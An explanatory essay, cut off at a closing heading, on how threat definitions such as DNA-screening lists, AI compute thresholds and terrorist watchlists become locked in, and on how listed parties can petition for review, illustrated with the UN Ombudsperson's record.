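# How to Keep Threat Definitions Open to Challenge After They Are Adopted

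## What a threat definition is and what it means to challenge one

A threat definition specifies what a defense system targets. Sanctions offices, health agencies, legislatures and software firms write them. A definition may be a list of terrorist organizations, a schedule of dangerous pathogens, a legal threshold above which an AI model counts as risky, or a rule in a classifier that blocks a payment. The body that adopts the definition is its designator. After that, border guards, banks, laboratories and computers act on it, mostly without anyone asking again whether it is right.

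A threat definition has up to three layers. The criterion is the general rule for what counts as a threat. An entry is a named person, group, substance, company or model that the designator has listed under the criterion. The detection rule is the operational test, now often software, that decides whether a case matches. Any layer can be wrong while the others are right, and correcting one may leave the others unchanged. Getting off a terrorist list matters a great deal to the man who was on it, but the criterion used to list him is still in force, and the designator can apply it to his brother the next day. If his bank's software matches similar spellings, it may also keep freezing his transfers.

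### A running example: screening DNA orders

Biologists order synthetic DNA by sending a sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and ships it. Some laboratories make their own with benchtop machines. Because a few sequences could help someone build a pathogen, many companies compare each order with a list of "sequences of concern" before making it. Together, the companies and machines form a distributed network in which each node runs its own copy of a test against a list that somebody else has largely drawn up.

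The criterion in the United States comes from health department guidance in the Federal Register (2023), which extended concern to sequences that "may contribute to pathogenicity or harm" when someone moves them into a new genetic setting. An entry is a particular gene in a database. The detection rule is the program that compares an order with the database and sets the degree of similarity that triggers human review.

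If experiments show that a listed gene plays no part in disease, the keeper of the database can remove it. But a neighboring gene listed on equally thin evidence will stay, because the criterion still covers any gene that "may" do harm. A benchtop machine with last year's database will also keep flagging the removed gene.

Control over the list has shifted. The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023. One executive order then made screening a condition of federal funding, and another countermanded it in 2025, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). The 2024 framework, which spelled out the funding condition, kept the definition separate from the screening databases. Providers were to screen against databases updated as new sequences of concern turned up, while an interagency group chosen by the White House science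 office was to reassess the definition before October 13, 2026, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. But in May 2025, seventeen months before that deadline, an order required agencies to revise or replace the whole framework, according to the *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* page of ASPR, the health department's preparedness office.

A new national policy followed on November 5, 2026. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, describes the arrangement. Researchers with federal money must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from suppliers that the government has approved, and those suppliers must verify their customers and screen their orders. The rules phase in over 340 days, and the job of carrying them out falls to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency, without much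 money to go with it. Everyone outside federally funded science remains uncovered unless Congress acts, a gap that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, takes up in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

As of December 2026, authority over the American list is divided. Federal officials have written the criterion and decide which suppliers may serve their grantees, suppliers do the matching, and the databases' role falls between the two. Foreign customers may come under the same rules without having had a say in them. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, points out that American market-access requirements could spread screening abroad through commercial pressure, without a treaty, while Britain, the European Union and New Zealand work on their own schemes. The risks she lists include regulatory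 capture, in which an industry comes to steer its own regulator.

### What the two kinds of error cost

A screening network can fail by flagging a harmless order (a false match) or by letting a dangerous order through (a missed match).

At worst, a missed match leads to an outbreak. Even when it doesn't, investigators have to rely on whatever records the supplier kept. GEN's *open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* therefore calls for providers to store orders and sequence data, so that someone can trace a threat the first check missed. A false match does much less harm each time. It may delay an experiment, make a customer explain an order, or take up an hour of someone's time. But false matches are much more common. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, quoted by 王, expects the new policy to add a great deal of work for biosafety officers at research institutions.

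Suppose a hypothetical network handles a million orders a year, ten of them dangerous, and its test catches nine of the ten while wrongly flagging one harmless order in a hundred. It will produce about 10,000 false matches and nine true ones. A stricter standard of resemblance would reduce the false matches but probably miss more dangerous orders, and a looser one would do the reverse. If a gene is wrongly listed, an order for that exact gene will be a false match under any standard, and only a challenge to the entry can fix that.

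People who run such systems worry about both errors, though not always with the same precision. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the biosecurity organization Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030. One goal is for 90% of providers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic red-teaming, tests in which friendly experts play the attacker. Another is for genetic material to stay cheap and easy to get for legitimate customers, but the list gives no figure for that goal.

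The engineer K. Eric Drexler explained this kind of lopsidedness in *Engines of Creation*, his 1986 book on nanotechnology. He observed that drug regulators take more criticism for one death from a new drug than for a thousand deaths from the lack of one, and that they regulate accordingly. Similarly, a designator takes more criticism for wrongly removing an entry than for leaving a useless one in place, and may never hear about the second mistake.

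Monrad and colleagues also want policies and disclosures to stay vague enough that a bad actor can't easily tell which providers might let an order through. That is a sensible defense, but it means an honest customer may have trouble finding out what he is supposed to dispute.

### Securitization and how it ends

The Copenhagen School, a group of international relations scholars, developed the best-known theory of why people accept a threat definition and the special powers that come with it. In 1995 Ole Wæver described security as a speech act, an utterance that does something, as a promise does. Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde turned the idea into a framework in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), they kept the traditional sense of security as a matter of survival but studied how an issue comes to count as one.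 They called this process securitization. Stritzel (2007) quotes a later formulation by Buzan and Wæver, in which a political community comes "to treat something as an existential threat to a valued referent object". The referent object is the thing under threat, such as a state, a people or an ecosystem.

Defining a threat takes a speaker who declares it, an audience that accepts the declaration, and exceptional measures that follow. The 1998 book, as quoted in E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border*, describes these as measures "beyond rules that would otherwise bind". The lawyer Fiona de Londras works through a case in the symposium that opens with Floyd's *Symposium introduction*. Seventeen days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1373 on an American initiative. The resolution obliged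 every member state to change its criminal law to suppress terrorist financing, enlarged the sanctions regime and set up a committee to monitor compliance. Nearly all the members reported on their progress within months. Their acceptance was only partly voluntary, since the Council had used its power to bind them.

Desecuritization returns an issue to ordinary politics, where people can bargain over it and vote on it. Floyd reports that, for Wæver, the idea works by drawing attention to the "inherently political nature of any designation of security issues", meaning that someone chose to call the issue a threat and could have chosen otherwise.

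Rita Floyd, of the University of Birmingham, thinks that some threats are real, though the theory might be read to mean that they are only talk. She also thinks that only a real threat can justify breaking ordinary rules. If she is right, a challenger has at least two possible arguments. They can deny that the danger exists or still exists, or they can accept that it exists and argue that ordinary measures would deal with it.

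Floyd also sets out three conditions for ending a securitization, which cover timing, action and long-term aim. On timing, a justified securitization must end once the original threat and any related new ones have been neutralized, while one that was never justified must end immediately. On action, the people in charge should ideally declare the end in public, and should immediately drop both the security language and the security measures. The long-term aim is to keep the securitization from starting again, which calls for repairing the damage it did. Floyd (2019), in *Just Termination of Securitization*, describes this repair as restoring the relationships that suffered, and uses the philosopher David Miller's account of remedial responsibility to work out who owes it. On her theory, actors are normally permitted to start a securitization but are obliged to end it when the time comes.

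Her critics in the symposium doubt that the duty will have much effect. Ian Loader, a criminologist, notes that officials often deny that they are securitizing anything, and that their whole case rests on urgency, so they are unlikely to wait while evidence is weighed carefully. De Londras objects more fundamentally that the measures that followed Resolution 1373 were never meant to be temporary exceptions. States changed their laws permanently, and the UN always renews the time-limited mandates of the bodies that oversee these measures. A theory about ending exceptions hardly applies to measures that have become the normal way of governing.

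That objection matters for DNA screening, which is not emergency rule. Floyd has in mind measures that most reasonable people would find unacceptable in ordinary times, and checking a mail-order gene is far milder. Her conditions apply to screening only by analogy, but the analogy is useful. "End it when the threat is gone" is a fair standard for a single entry as well as for a war on terror, and "drop the measures immediately" is hard to meet when the measure is software running in many places. Her conditions don't include a procedure for someone other than the designator to force a decision on whether the threat is gone.

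### Defenses that run by themselves

Drexler met this problem early, when he proposed "active shields", automated defenses that would hunt down dangerous self-replicating machines much as white blood cells hunt bacteria. His simplest example is in space: a system that senses missile launches, assesses whether they amount to a first strike, and shoots. It would fire only at massive flights of missiles, whoever had launched them, and no general would have day-to-day command of it. Drexler thought rivals could then trust the shield not to become a weapon. For the same reason, he wanted the institutions behind such projects to have "a great built-in inertia regarding their objectives". He also wanted checks and balances, and purposes and methods open to public scrutiny. These aims are in tension, because a trigger that no general can alter is also hard for anyone to correct. If the definition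 behind it is wrong, the shield will consistently repeat the error.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposes what he calls d/acc, a program for speeding up technologies that favor defense without giving more power to a central authority. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) sorts digital defenses by how hard it is to agree on who the attacker is. He calls them cyber defense when agreement is easy and info defense when it is hard. He admits that decentralized groups are bad at deciding what to act against. When he proposed letting participants in a crowdfunding scheme for public goods pay to reduce a project's funding, many of them hated the idea. He notes that even very democratic organizations often leave the response to harms to a central board.

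Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, rejects letting any single elite decide what is "good or evil" for everyone else, and gives an example of how quickly a criterion can become outdated. A 2024 California bill singled out AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a model that was state of the art at the time for about $6 million. Buterin concluded that the bill, like most regulation, was "overfitted to the present-day situation".

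### The questions a challenge raises

Suppose a university laboratory orders the same harmless gene every month, and each order is held up because the gene is on the list. The laboratory first needs standing, the right to start a challenge and have somebody decide it. The supplier only checks orders against the list, and the agency responsible for the list may not take complaints from customers. If someone does hear the case, much will depend on who has the burden of proof, the duty to produce evidence and to lose if it falls short. The laboratory may have to show that the gene is harmless, or the agency may have to show that it is dangerous.

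If nobody reviews an entry, a default rule decides whether it stays or lapses. It also matters whether an insider has the job of arguing for removal, because the people who compiled the list can't be expected to volunteer.

When a challenge succeeds and the written definition changes, the change still has to reach every supplier's software and every benchtop machine. That takes contestability, the property of a decision system that lets the people it affects dispute its outcomes or rules, obtain a review and get them changed. The people who wrote the first definition chose its criterion, and so chose what every later challenger would have to argue against. If the definition now survives only because it came first, a condition known as lock-in, it matters a good deal who those drafters were and whether the same people will write the next one.

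## How first definitions become hard to change, and when that is wanted

A threat definition may last for decades because it is right or because it came first, which is called lock-in. Outsiders find it hard to tell which, since officials will defend the definition either way. Economists and political scientists, mostly studying railways, budgets and legislatures, have identified several ways in which an early choice gains an advantage over later and better ones. Much of their work applies to lists of threats, but the evidence is stronger for some causes of lock-in than for others.

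### Increasing returns

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models people choosing between technologies that improve as more people adopt them. In the model, chance early events can lock an economy into a technology that is not necessarily the efficient one, and ordinary taxes and subsidies will not easily displace it. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, describes this kind of feedback in railway gauge. A track gauge is more valuable to a railway when more of the lines it connects to share it, which magnifies small early differences in popularity.

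Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, illustrates the process with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball, returns it with another of the same color, and repeats. The first draw moves one color's share from a half to two thirds, while the hundredth moves it by less than a percentage point. The mixture always settles somewhere between nearly all red and nearly all black, and the early draws largely determine where.

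Pierson takes four conditions for this kind of process from Arthur's work, and DNA screening plausibly meets all of them. Set-up costs are high, because a supplier has to build its software around a particular database. Staff learn from experience which matches are usually false. Suppliers benefit from coordination, since one that uses the same definition as its customers and regulators has fewer disputes to settle. And companies that expect one definition to become the national standard will build for it early, which helps make it the standard.

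Legal thresholds for AI models are at an earlier stage. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the AI-specific thresholds that existed by January 2025 relied mainly on the amount of computation used to train a model. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act set its at 10²⁵. Such thresholds are a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure. Once developers have built their record-keeping around computation, a regulator who wants to test what a model can do instead has to ask them to start again. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings on AI, quotes Langdon Winner, who wrote in 1980 that "by far the greatest latitude of choice exists the very first time" someone introduces a technique, before equipment, investment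 and habit fix the choice in place.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that bad lock-in is common. They argue that if a better option exists, investors who expect to profit from it will pay to get it started. Pierson replies that this argument hardly applies to public rules, whatever its merits for products. A biologist with a better definition of a dangerous sequence can't patent it and take customers from the government. Politicians also look ahead less than investors do. In 1981 Ronald Reagan's budget director, David Stockman, declined to spend political capital on Social Security's long-term finances, which he called "some other guy's problem". An agency head who rewrites a criterion is in a similar position, because the new software, retraining and complaints come this year, while the benefit arrives under a successor.

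A government can sometimes force everyone onto a new path at once. Pierson's example is Britain's shift to metric units, and the 2025 White House order to rewrite the American DNA screening framework is arguably another. But Pierson adds that going metric was fairly cheap and mostly required everyone to switch together.

### Vetoes and the power to propose

Some definitions survive because too many people would have to agree on a replacement. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, introduced the term "veto player" for any person or body whose agreement a change requires. Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, built a theory on the "winset" of the status quo, the set of outcomes that every veto player would accept in its place. The winset tends to be small when there are many veto players, when they disagree widely, and when each is internally united. If it is small enough,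 no large change is possible.

In a hypothetical case, three bodies must all agree to change a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The legislature would prefer 10²⁴, the safety agency 10²⁶ and the trade ministry 10²⁷. The legislature will block any increase, and the other two will block any decrease. The threshold stays at 10²⁵, though none of the three would have chosen it.

Who may make proposals also matters. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied an official who wants the largest possible budget and can offer voters a single figure to accept or reject. If they reject it, spending reverts to a fall-back set by law. The worse the fall-back is for voters, the larger the budget the official can get. For example, a voter who wants to spend 100 and dislikes overspending and underspending equally will accept a budget as high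 as 140 if the fall-back is 60, and as high as 180 if it is 20.

Romer and Rosenthal proposed Oregon's school districts as a test. A school board there could levy a certain amount without a vote, but needed voters' approval each year to levy more. Simplifying a little, the law set this amount at the district's 1916 spending, raised by 6% a year. The model therefore predicts that, among districts where this amount was less than the typical voter wanted, boards would have the most leverage some sixty years later in those that had spent least in 1916.

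Right after an attack, a drafting agency that prefers a broad threat definition to a narrow one has an advantage, because legislators who reject its proposal are left with no definition at all. They will therefore accept one much broader than they would like. (The Security Council's quick vote for Resolution 1373 at least fits this pattern.) Once adopted, the broad definition stays in force unless an amendment passes. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, an official does best to propose nothing when the outcome without a proposal already exceeds what the median voter wants. If only the agency can propose amendments, the definition will therefore stay too broad even when a majority would vote to narrow it.

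Tsebelis points out that control of the agenda matters less when veto players make the status quo harder to change. Giving outsiders the right to propose a narrower definition will achieve little if three other bodies can each veto it.

### Copied lists

The American terrorist watchlist shows how copying an entry into other databases makes it hard to change. The government created the list in March 2004 by merging separate agencies' lists. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Terrorist Watchlist Nomination Practices* (2009), the center that runs it exported the list every night to databases for borders, visas, air travel and policing, and to some foreign governments. The Washington Times (2023) reported from a Senate inquiry that the list had grown from 150,000 records to at least 1.8 million in two decades, and that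 more than 500 entities, including college police forces, had access to some of the data. The inquiry's report, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Mislabeled as a Threat*, criticizes the executive branch for not revealing which agencies and companies have access.

So a man who gets his name off the list can't find out who still has a copy. Just Security's *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul* notes that even people who win removal may go on facing scrutiny, and that the government may put them back on the No Fly List on much the same grounds. Several listed people have alleged that banks froze their accounts. Copying also protects the original, because an agency that drops a name while its partners keep it will have to explain the difference. (The partners' copies may even look like independent confirmation, a statistical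 mistake that matters when several bodies draft lists.)

Countries can adopt whole criteria in the same way. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) uses the term "definition-taker" for a country that regulates AI by thresholds it did not write and cannot revise. The paper argues that such a country also inherits the interests behind those thresholds. It says the power to define artificial general intelligence, or AGI, lies with a few leading laboratories, the governments able to regulate them, and the people who write standards and benchmarks. A company in a definition-taking country can complain to its own regulator, but that regulator cannot change the threshold.

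### Blame

The lopsided blame that Drexler saw in drug regulation suggests another cause. An official who wrongly removes a name from the list may have to answer for an attack, while a harmless person left on it may not even know why he keeps missing flights, so a cautious official will keep the name.

The watchlist audits show less clearly than one might expect that officials are afraid to remove names. The inspector general's staff reviewed 216 terrorism investigations at three FBI field offices. In 8% of the closed cases they reviewed, the FBI had failed to take the subject off the list as its policy required, and in 72% it had failed to do so on time. But the FBI also failed to list subjects in 15% of the investigations and processed 78% of initial nominations late, which suggests overwork or carelessness rather than a specific reluctance to remove names.

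A later audit found that adding suspects who were not under FBI investigation to the list took an average of 44 business days, while removing cleared former suspects took 78 days, according to The Washington Times (2014). Forty-four business days is about two calendar months, so if the 78 are calendar days, the difference is only a little over two weeks. The figures also cover different groups of people.

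Officials who keep names on the list are sometimes criticized too. The Washington Times (2009) reported that when the 2009 audit came out, Senator Charles Grassley worried about terrorists entering the country, but Senator Patrick Leahy called the late removals "unacceptable". Leahy was complaining about a percentage, though, whereas a mistaken removal that ended in an attack would put a specific person's name and photograph in the news and probably lead to hearings.

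The audit found that FBI staff who listed people based on fingerprints had no formal process for removing them, and neither did the staff who listed at least 73 people through intelligence reports. Those names could stay on the list indefinitely, even if fear played no part.

### Evidence that nobody collects

When the FBI closes an investigation, it largely stops learning about the person. If the person's name stays on the list, the listing is based on what was in the file when the case closed. In February 2008 the list contained 68,669 identities that came from the FBI, and 35% of them belonged to cases with no current terrorism designation. Many of the people in the auditors' sample had belonged on the list at first but should have been removed when their cases closed, including one who stayed on for nearly five years.

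The government's priorities seem to have changed little since. In January 2025, the federal Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported that the government "prioritizes acquiring new terrorism information over reviewing the existing information", as quoted by Just Security. The board recommended that the agencies refine what they count as current information. For an analyst with one free hour, a new lead is probably worth more than an old file. But if every analyst always makes that choice, nobody reviews the old files, and the lack of new evidence starts to look like a reason to leave the entries unchanged.

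Pierson describes how people in settings as unclear as politics fit what they learn into an existing mental map, accepting what confirms it and filtering out what doesn't. In DNA screening, incentives could also keep out evidence against an existing definition. A biologist who has to justify every order of a listed gene may study a different one instead, so the experiments that might have shown that the listed gene is not a threat never happen.

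### Lock-in through AI systems

A group can keep collecting evidence and still fail to correct a mistake. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models one AI system and many users, all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user takes noisy measurements and also consults the AI, which has learned from the users. Because users treat the AI's answer as independent, they mistake their own beliefs for new confirmation. They count the same evidence twice, pass their increased confidence on to the AI, and then count that evidence again.

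Whether this does lasting harm depends on how much the AI and its users trust each other. Let N be the number of participants including the AI, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the AI's. The group's estimates converge on the truth with probability one if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, and with probability zero if it is above 1. With 100 users and one AI, weights just above 0.1 on each side push it above 1.

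The real-world evidence is weaker than the theorem. Qiu and colleagues had 100 simulated users consult a simulated authority on four contested topics, and opinion converged near one extreme or the other each time. In more than 800,000 conversations between real people and ChatGPT models, they found that the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages turned downward after all three model updates they could test. But over the whole period, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users, and only two of six checks on individual heavy users were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and note that fact-checking and other independent sources of knowledge counteract this convergence.

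The same loop could form around a threat classifier. If analysts consult its score before labeling a case, and engineers then retrain it on those labels, some of its apparent accuracy comes from its earlier scores influencing the labels. A wrong detection rule could then look better supported every year.

Early choices can also persist inside AI models. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) uses "foundational imprints" to describe early technical and governance decisions that leave traces in later systems. It cites reports that some Chinese models refuse politically sensitive requests in ways consistent with national content rules. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on the long-term future, describes a more extreme case in which a dominant power has an AGI enforce a constitution. The AGI's keepers store copies of it in several places and occasionally reload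 the original to check that its successors still have the same goals. Rules have drifted in the past partly because the people who enforced them died and their replacements thought differently. This arrangement would remove that source of change, so a threat definition in the constitution could outlast everyone who remembered the reason for it. The essay claims only that the chance of such institutions arising is large enough to matter.

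### How long a wrong entry lasts

When few people challenge a list, wrong entries stay on it for years and accumulate. Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that the designator adds 20 wrong entries a year, someone challenges 5% of the wrong entries on the list each year, and 70% of those challenges succeed. The removal rate is then 0.05 × 0.70, or 3.5% a year, so a wrong entry lasts about 29 years on average (1/0.035). The number of wrong entries grows until removals equal additions, at about 571 entries (20/0.035).

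| Illustrative case | Removal rate | Average life of a wrong entry | Stock settles near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3.5% | 29 years | 571 |
| Three times as many challenges | 10.5% | 9.5 years | 190 |
| Every challenge succeeds | 5% | 20 years | 400 |
| Half as many challenges succeed | 1.75% | 57 years | 1,143 |
| Half as many wrong additions | 3.5% | 29 years | 286 |

The challenge rate could rise twentyfold, but fairer hearings can't raise the success rate above 100%. More careful listing reduces the number of wrong entries but doesn't help people who are already wrongly listed. If the rates stay the same after a one-time purge of all wrong entries, their number will be halfway back to 571 in about 20 years.

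The model assumes that the rates are constant, that a failed challenge doesn't prejudice the next one, and that the designator neither relists anyone nor removes anyone unprompted. Its least realistic assumption is that every wrong entry is equally likely to be challenged. Suppose instead that half the new wrong entries are challenged at a rate of 10% a year, and the other half never are because the people listed don't know about it. The average rate for new entries is still 5%, but the first group levels off at about 143 entries, while the second grows by ten a year for as long as the list exists.

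It is hard to estimate how often the government removes wrong entries from its watchlist, because nobody outside the government knows how many entries are wrong. According to Just Security, about 6,000 Americans were on the watchlist, 268 of them filed complaints in 2022 and 2023, and the government removed roughly a third of those who complained. That means about 2% of listed Americans complained each year, and the government removed about 45 a year. If all the removals were of wrong entries, the yearly removal rate for wrong entries was about 7.5% if 600 entries were wrong, or 1.5% if 3,000 were. Some of the removals may instead reflect new information about people whom the government had good reason to list at the time.

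### The case for leaving definitions alone

Deterrence needs some rigidity. A financier who expects a terrorist designation to lapse after the next election can simply wait. Pierson gives the classic example of a king who lets parliament control taxation. Because he can no longer seize his subjects' wealth at will, they invest, and he ends up richer. Tsebelis cites Witold Henisz's finding that growth and investment are higher in countries whose political systems can't easily change the economic rules. That evidence is about investors, and sanctions targets may behave differently, but both have to guess whether a rule will last.

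Partners also need stability. While a change to a list of dangerous sequences is still spreading, a customer refused by one supplier can try another that still uses the old version. The more often the list changes, the more time the network spends with suppliers using different versions.

Challenges can also remove real threats from the list. An extremist group with a respectable front, or a company whose model sits just above a legal threshold, may have better lawyers than a laboratory waiting for a gene. It can also try again every year. If each attempt has a 5% chance of wrongly succeeding, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 40%. In the model, suppose the list also holds 1,000 correct entries, 5% of them are challenged each year, and 2% of those challenges succeed by mistake. The list then loses one real threat a year on average. Tripling the challenges raises that to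 three, which may be too many if the entries are pathogens.

Pierson quotes the political scientist Terry Moe on designers who build agencies that "even they cannot control" to keep opponents from controlling those agencies later. Drexler wanted institutional inertia in his active shields for a similar reason. These arguments better support protecting a definition from capture than making it hard to correct.

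When a rule is stable, people can also plan to stay just inside it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which adapts the Basel III rules for banks to AI, warns that fixed thresholds invite strategic behavior, as bank regulators had already found. It favors thresholds that move with the pace of AI progress, partly because developers would find it harder to time releases around them.

The choice between credibility and flexibility may be less stark than it seems. *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs* uses the theory of repeated games to argue that some countries can have more of both than others. A designator could, for example, commit firmly to a criterion and a procedure for challenges, while adding and removing entries as the evidence changes. Partners and adversaries would then know what to expect, even though any name could be removed.

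### Stability on present evidence

Tsebelis declines to judge whether policy stability is good, since that depends on whether the status quo is worth keeping. A fairly direct test for a threat definition is whether a designator with today's evidence and no existing list would adopt it now. If so, its age is no objection. The definition's survival alone doesn't show that it would pass this test, and Pierson warns against assuming that an institution must be useful because it still exists.

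Sometimes nobody would adopt a definition afresh, but replacing it would cost too much. That can be an honest reason to keep it. A country with thousands of miles of track in an inferior gauge may be right to keep that gauge. But the designator should then state the cost and argue that it justifies keeping the definition, without pretending that the definition is accurate. This argument is much stronger for some layers than for others. Changing a criterion may mean new software and training across a whole network. Removing a name from the FBI's part of the watchlist required the same form as adding one, so switching costs will seldom justify keeping a wrong entry.

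Even a fair-looking comparison can favor the incumbent. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) examines AI systems that keep their current version until a new candidate beats its score. The current version was chosen partly for its high score, and some of that score may have been luck. Suppose a screening program that is really 80% accurate scored 84% on the test that got it chosen. A rival that is really 82% accurate, and scores 82% on the same test, will lose. The paper calls this lock-in and presents it as a possible mechanism, but does not isolate the size of its effect. The remedy in the example is to run both programs on fresh cases, where the incumbent's luck is unlikely to repeat. Entries on a list that people wrote by hand also need to be checked against new evidence, because the evidence in the old file was already used to put them on the list.

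## The right to petition: who may ask for a definition to be reconsidered

New evidence about an old listing does no good unless someone has to look at it. For years, nobody had to look at evidence from people on the UN Security Council's terrorist list. The Council set up the list after a 1999 resolution against the Taliban and later extended it to Al-Qaida. It accepted requests for removal only from governments, so a listed person had to persuade a state to make the request, and the state he lived in might be the one that had proposed his name. In 2006 the Council let listed people write to an office in the UN Secretariat, which passed their letters on to the governments concerned. It created an Ombudsperson in December 2009, a year after the European Court of Justice had struck down Europe's enforcement of a listing in the Kadi case.

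### From petition to decision

The Ombudsperson deals only with the list for Al-Qaida and ISIL (also known as Da'esh or Islamic State). People on the list face an asset freeze, a travel ban and an arms embargo in every UN member state. A committee with the same fifteen members as the Security Council decides who is listed. *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, 2024) gives the dates for Yassine Chekkouri, who won his removal from the list that year. His case is a fair guide to how long each stage takes.

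The petitioner begins by explaining in writing why he does not meet, or no longer meets, the criteria for listing. There are few formalities. If the petition addresses the criteria, the Ombudsperson accepts it and sends it to the committee. In Chekkouri's case, this happened on June 23, 2023.

Next the Ombudsperson gathers information from governments, chiefly the designating state (which proposed the listing) and the states where the petitioner lives and holds citizenship. This takes four months, or six with an extension, as it did for Chekkouri. If no designating state objects to removal, the Ombudsperson can shorten this stage. In the six months to September 2024, some designating states sent detailed evidence and others sent only their position. In the two cases that closed during that period, seven states never replied. Some of the evidence is secret, and the Office has 22 standing agreements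 or arrangements for seeing such material.

A dialogue period follows, which lasts two months, or four with an extension. The Ombudsperson asks the petitioner questions, usually travels to interview him, and then writes a comprehensive report that ends with a recommendation. The committee received the report on Chekkouri in April 2024 and heard the Ombudsperson present it on June 21.

If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping the name on the list, it stays unless a committee member proposes removal and every other member agrees. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the sanctions end sixty days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all fifteen members agree within that time to keep them. If the members disagree, any one of them can have the chair refer the question to the Security Council, which has another sixty days to decide under its ordinary voting rules, including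 the veto. The sanctions stay in force until the Council decides.

This is a form of reverse consensus, and the dates suggest that the committee mostly lets the deadline pass. Chekkouri came off the list 63 days after the presentation. Lionel Dumont, the next successful petitioner, came off exactly 60 days after his. In three recent cases that ended in refusal, the committee decided on the day of the presentation. According to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson, the committee had never overturned a recommendation up to 2024. In practice, the Ombudsperson therefore comes close to deciding cases, and every government on the committee can tell its voters that it never voted to take anyone off a terrorist list.

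The Ombudsperson asks whether there is now enough information to provide a reasonable and credible basis for the listing. A petitioner can win because he never had anything to do with Al-Qaida or because he left it. A criminal conviction counts as evidence but is not decisive. Since the Ombudsperson makes no assumptions about what the committee knew when it added the name, removal is not a finding that the committee was wrong. That probably makes removal easier for governments to accept, but it also means the committee can lose a case without learning how the name came to be listed.

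Since June 2024, petitioners have received a redacted copy of the comprehensive report instead of a summary. But they get it after the decision, and nobody else outside the process sees it, so a lawyer preparing someone else's petition can't look up why earlier ones failed.

### The record

By September 26, 2024, the Office had accepted 111 petitions, and the committee had decided 102 of them through the full procedure, granting 71 and refusing 31. Because one petition can cover several names, the successful petitions took 66 people and 28 organizations off the list. According to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025), by March 28, 2025, the Office had accepted 112 petitions and the committee had decided 105, granting 72 and refusing 33.

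So about 69% of petitioners who got a decision won. The rate has fallen a long way, though. United Nations (2013) figures for July of that year show two refusals in 34 completed cases. United Nations (2019) figures for February 2019 show 17 refusals in 74. The later decisions can be had by subtraction:

| Period | Decided | Granted | Refused | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to February 2019 | 74 | 57 | 17 | 77% |
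| February 2019 to September 2024 | 28 | 14 | 14 | 50% |
| September 2024 to March 2025 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 33% |

The last row has too few decisions to mean much, but 15 successes in 31 decisions since 2019 is a real change from the early years. There are several possible reasons. The people with the strongest cases had been waiting longest and probably applied first. The committee may have become more careful about whom it listed once it knew someone would check. Or successive Ombudspersons may have applied the same words more strictly. The comprehensive reports might settle the question, but they are confidential.

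The 69% rate covers only people who petitioned, so it is little help in estimating how many entries are wrong among the several hundred people who haven't. Petitioners select themselves, presumably partly on whether they expect to win. A man who left Al-Qaida twenty years ago has good reason to invite an interview about it, while a man who is still raising money for the group has little.

### Why so few people apply

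In early 2025 the list had about 250 people and 90 organizations on it. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson accepted four petitions in the half-year covered by its *Letter dated 28 March 2024 from the Ombudsperson* (2024), none in the next half-year and one in the half-year after that. That is a little over three petitions a year, or roughly one a year for every hundred names.

The Ombudsperson's explanation is that many listed people don't know the procedure exists. The Office has pressed governments to tell people that they are listed and can apply, and has held briefings in Southeast Asia, a region its earlier outreach had missed. Lack of awareness can't be the only reason, because some listed people are dead or in hiding. Others may think removal from the UN list would help them little while they remain on a separate US list, which most international banks also check.

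Having a lawyer also seems to matter. Counsel assisted in 64 of the first 111 cases. The other 47 petitioners went without, so a lawyer is not essential, but the Office says that legal help keeps a petitioner's reasons clear and consistent, and it has been recruiting lawyers who will work for free. Someone with money, education and a home in a country with a functioning legal profession is more likely to find out about the procedure and to use it well. If wrong entries are most frequent among poor men with common names in badly governed places, petitions will tend to miss them.

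### A judge on a consultant's contract

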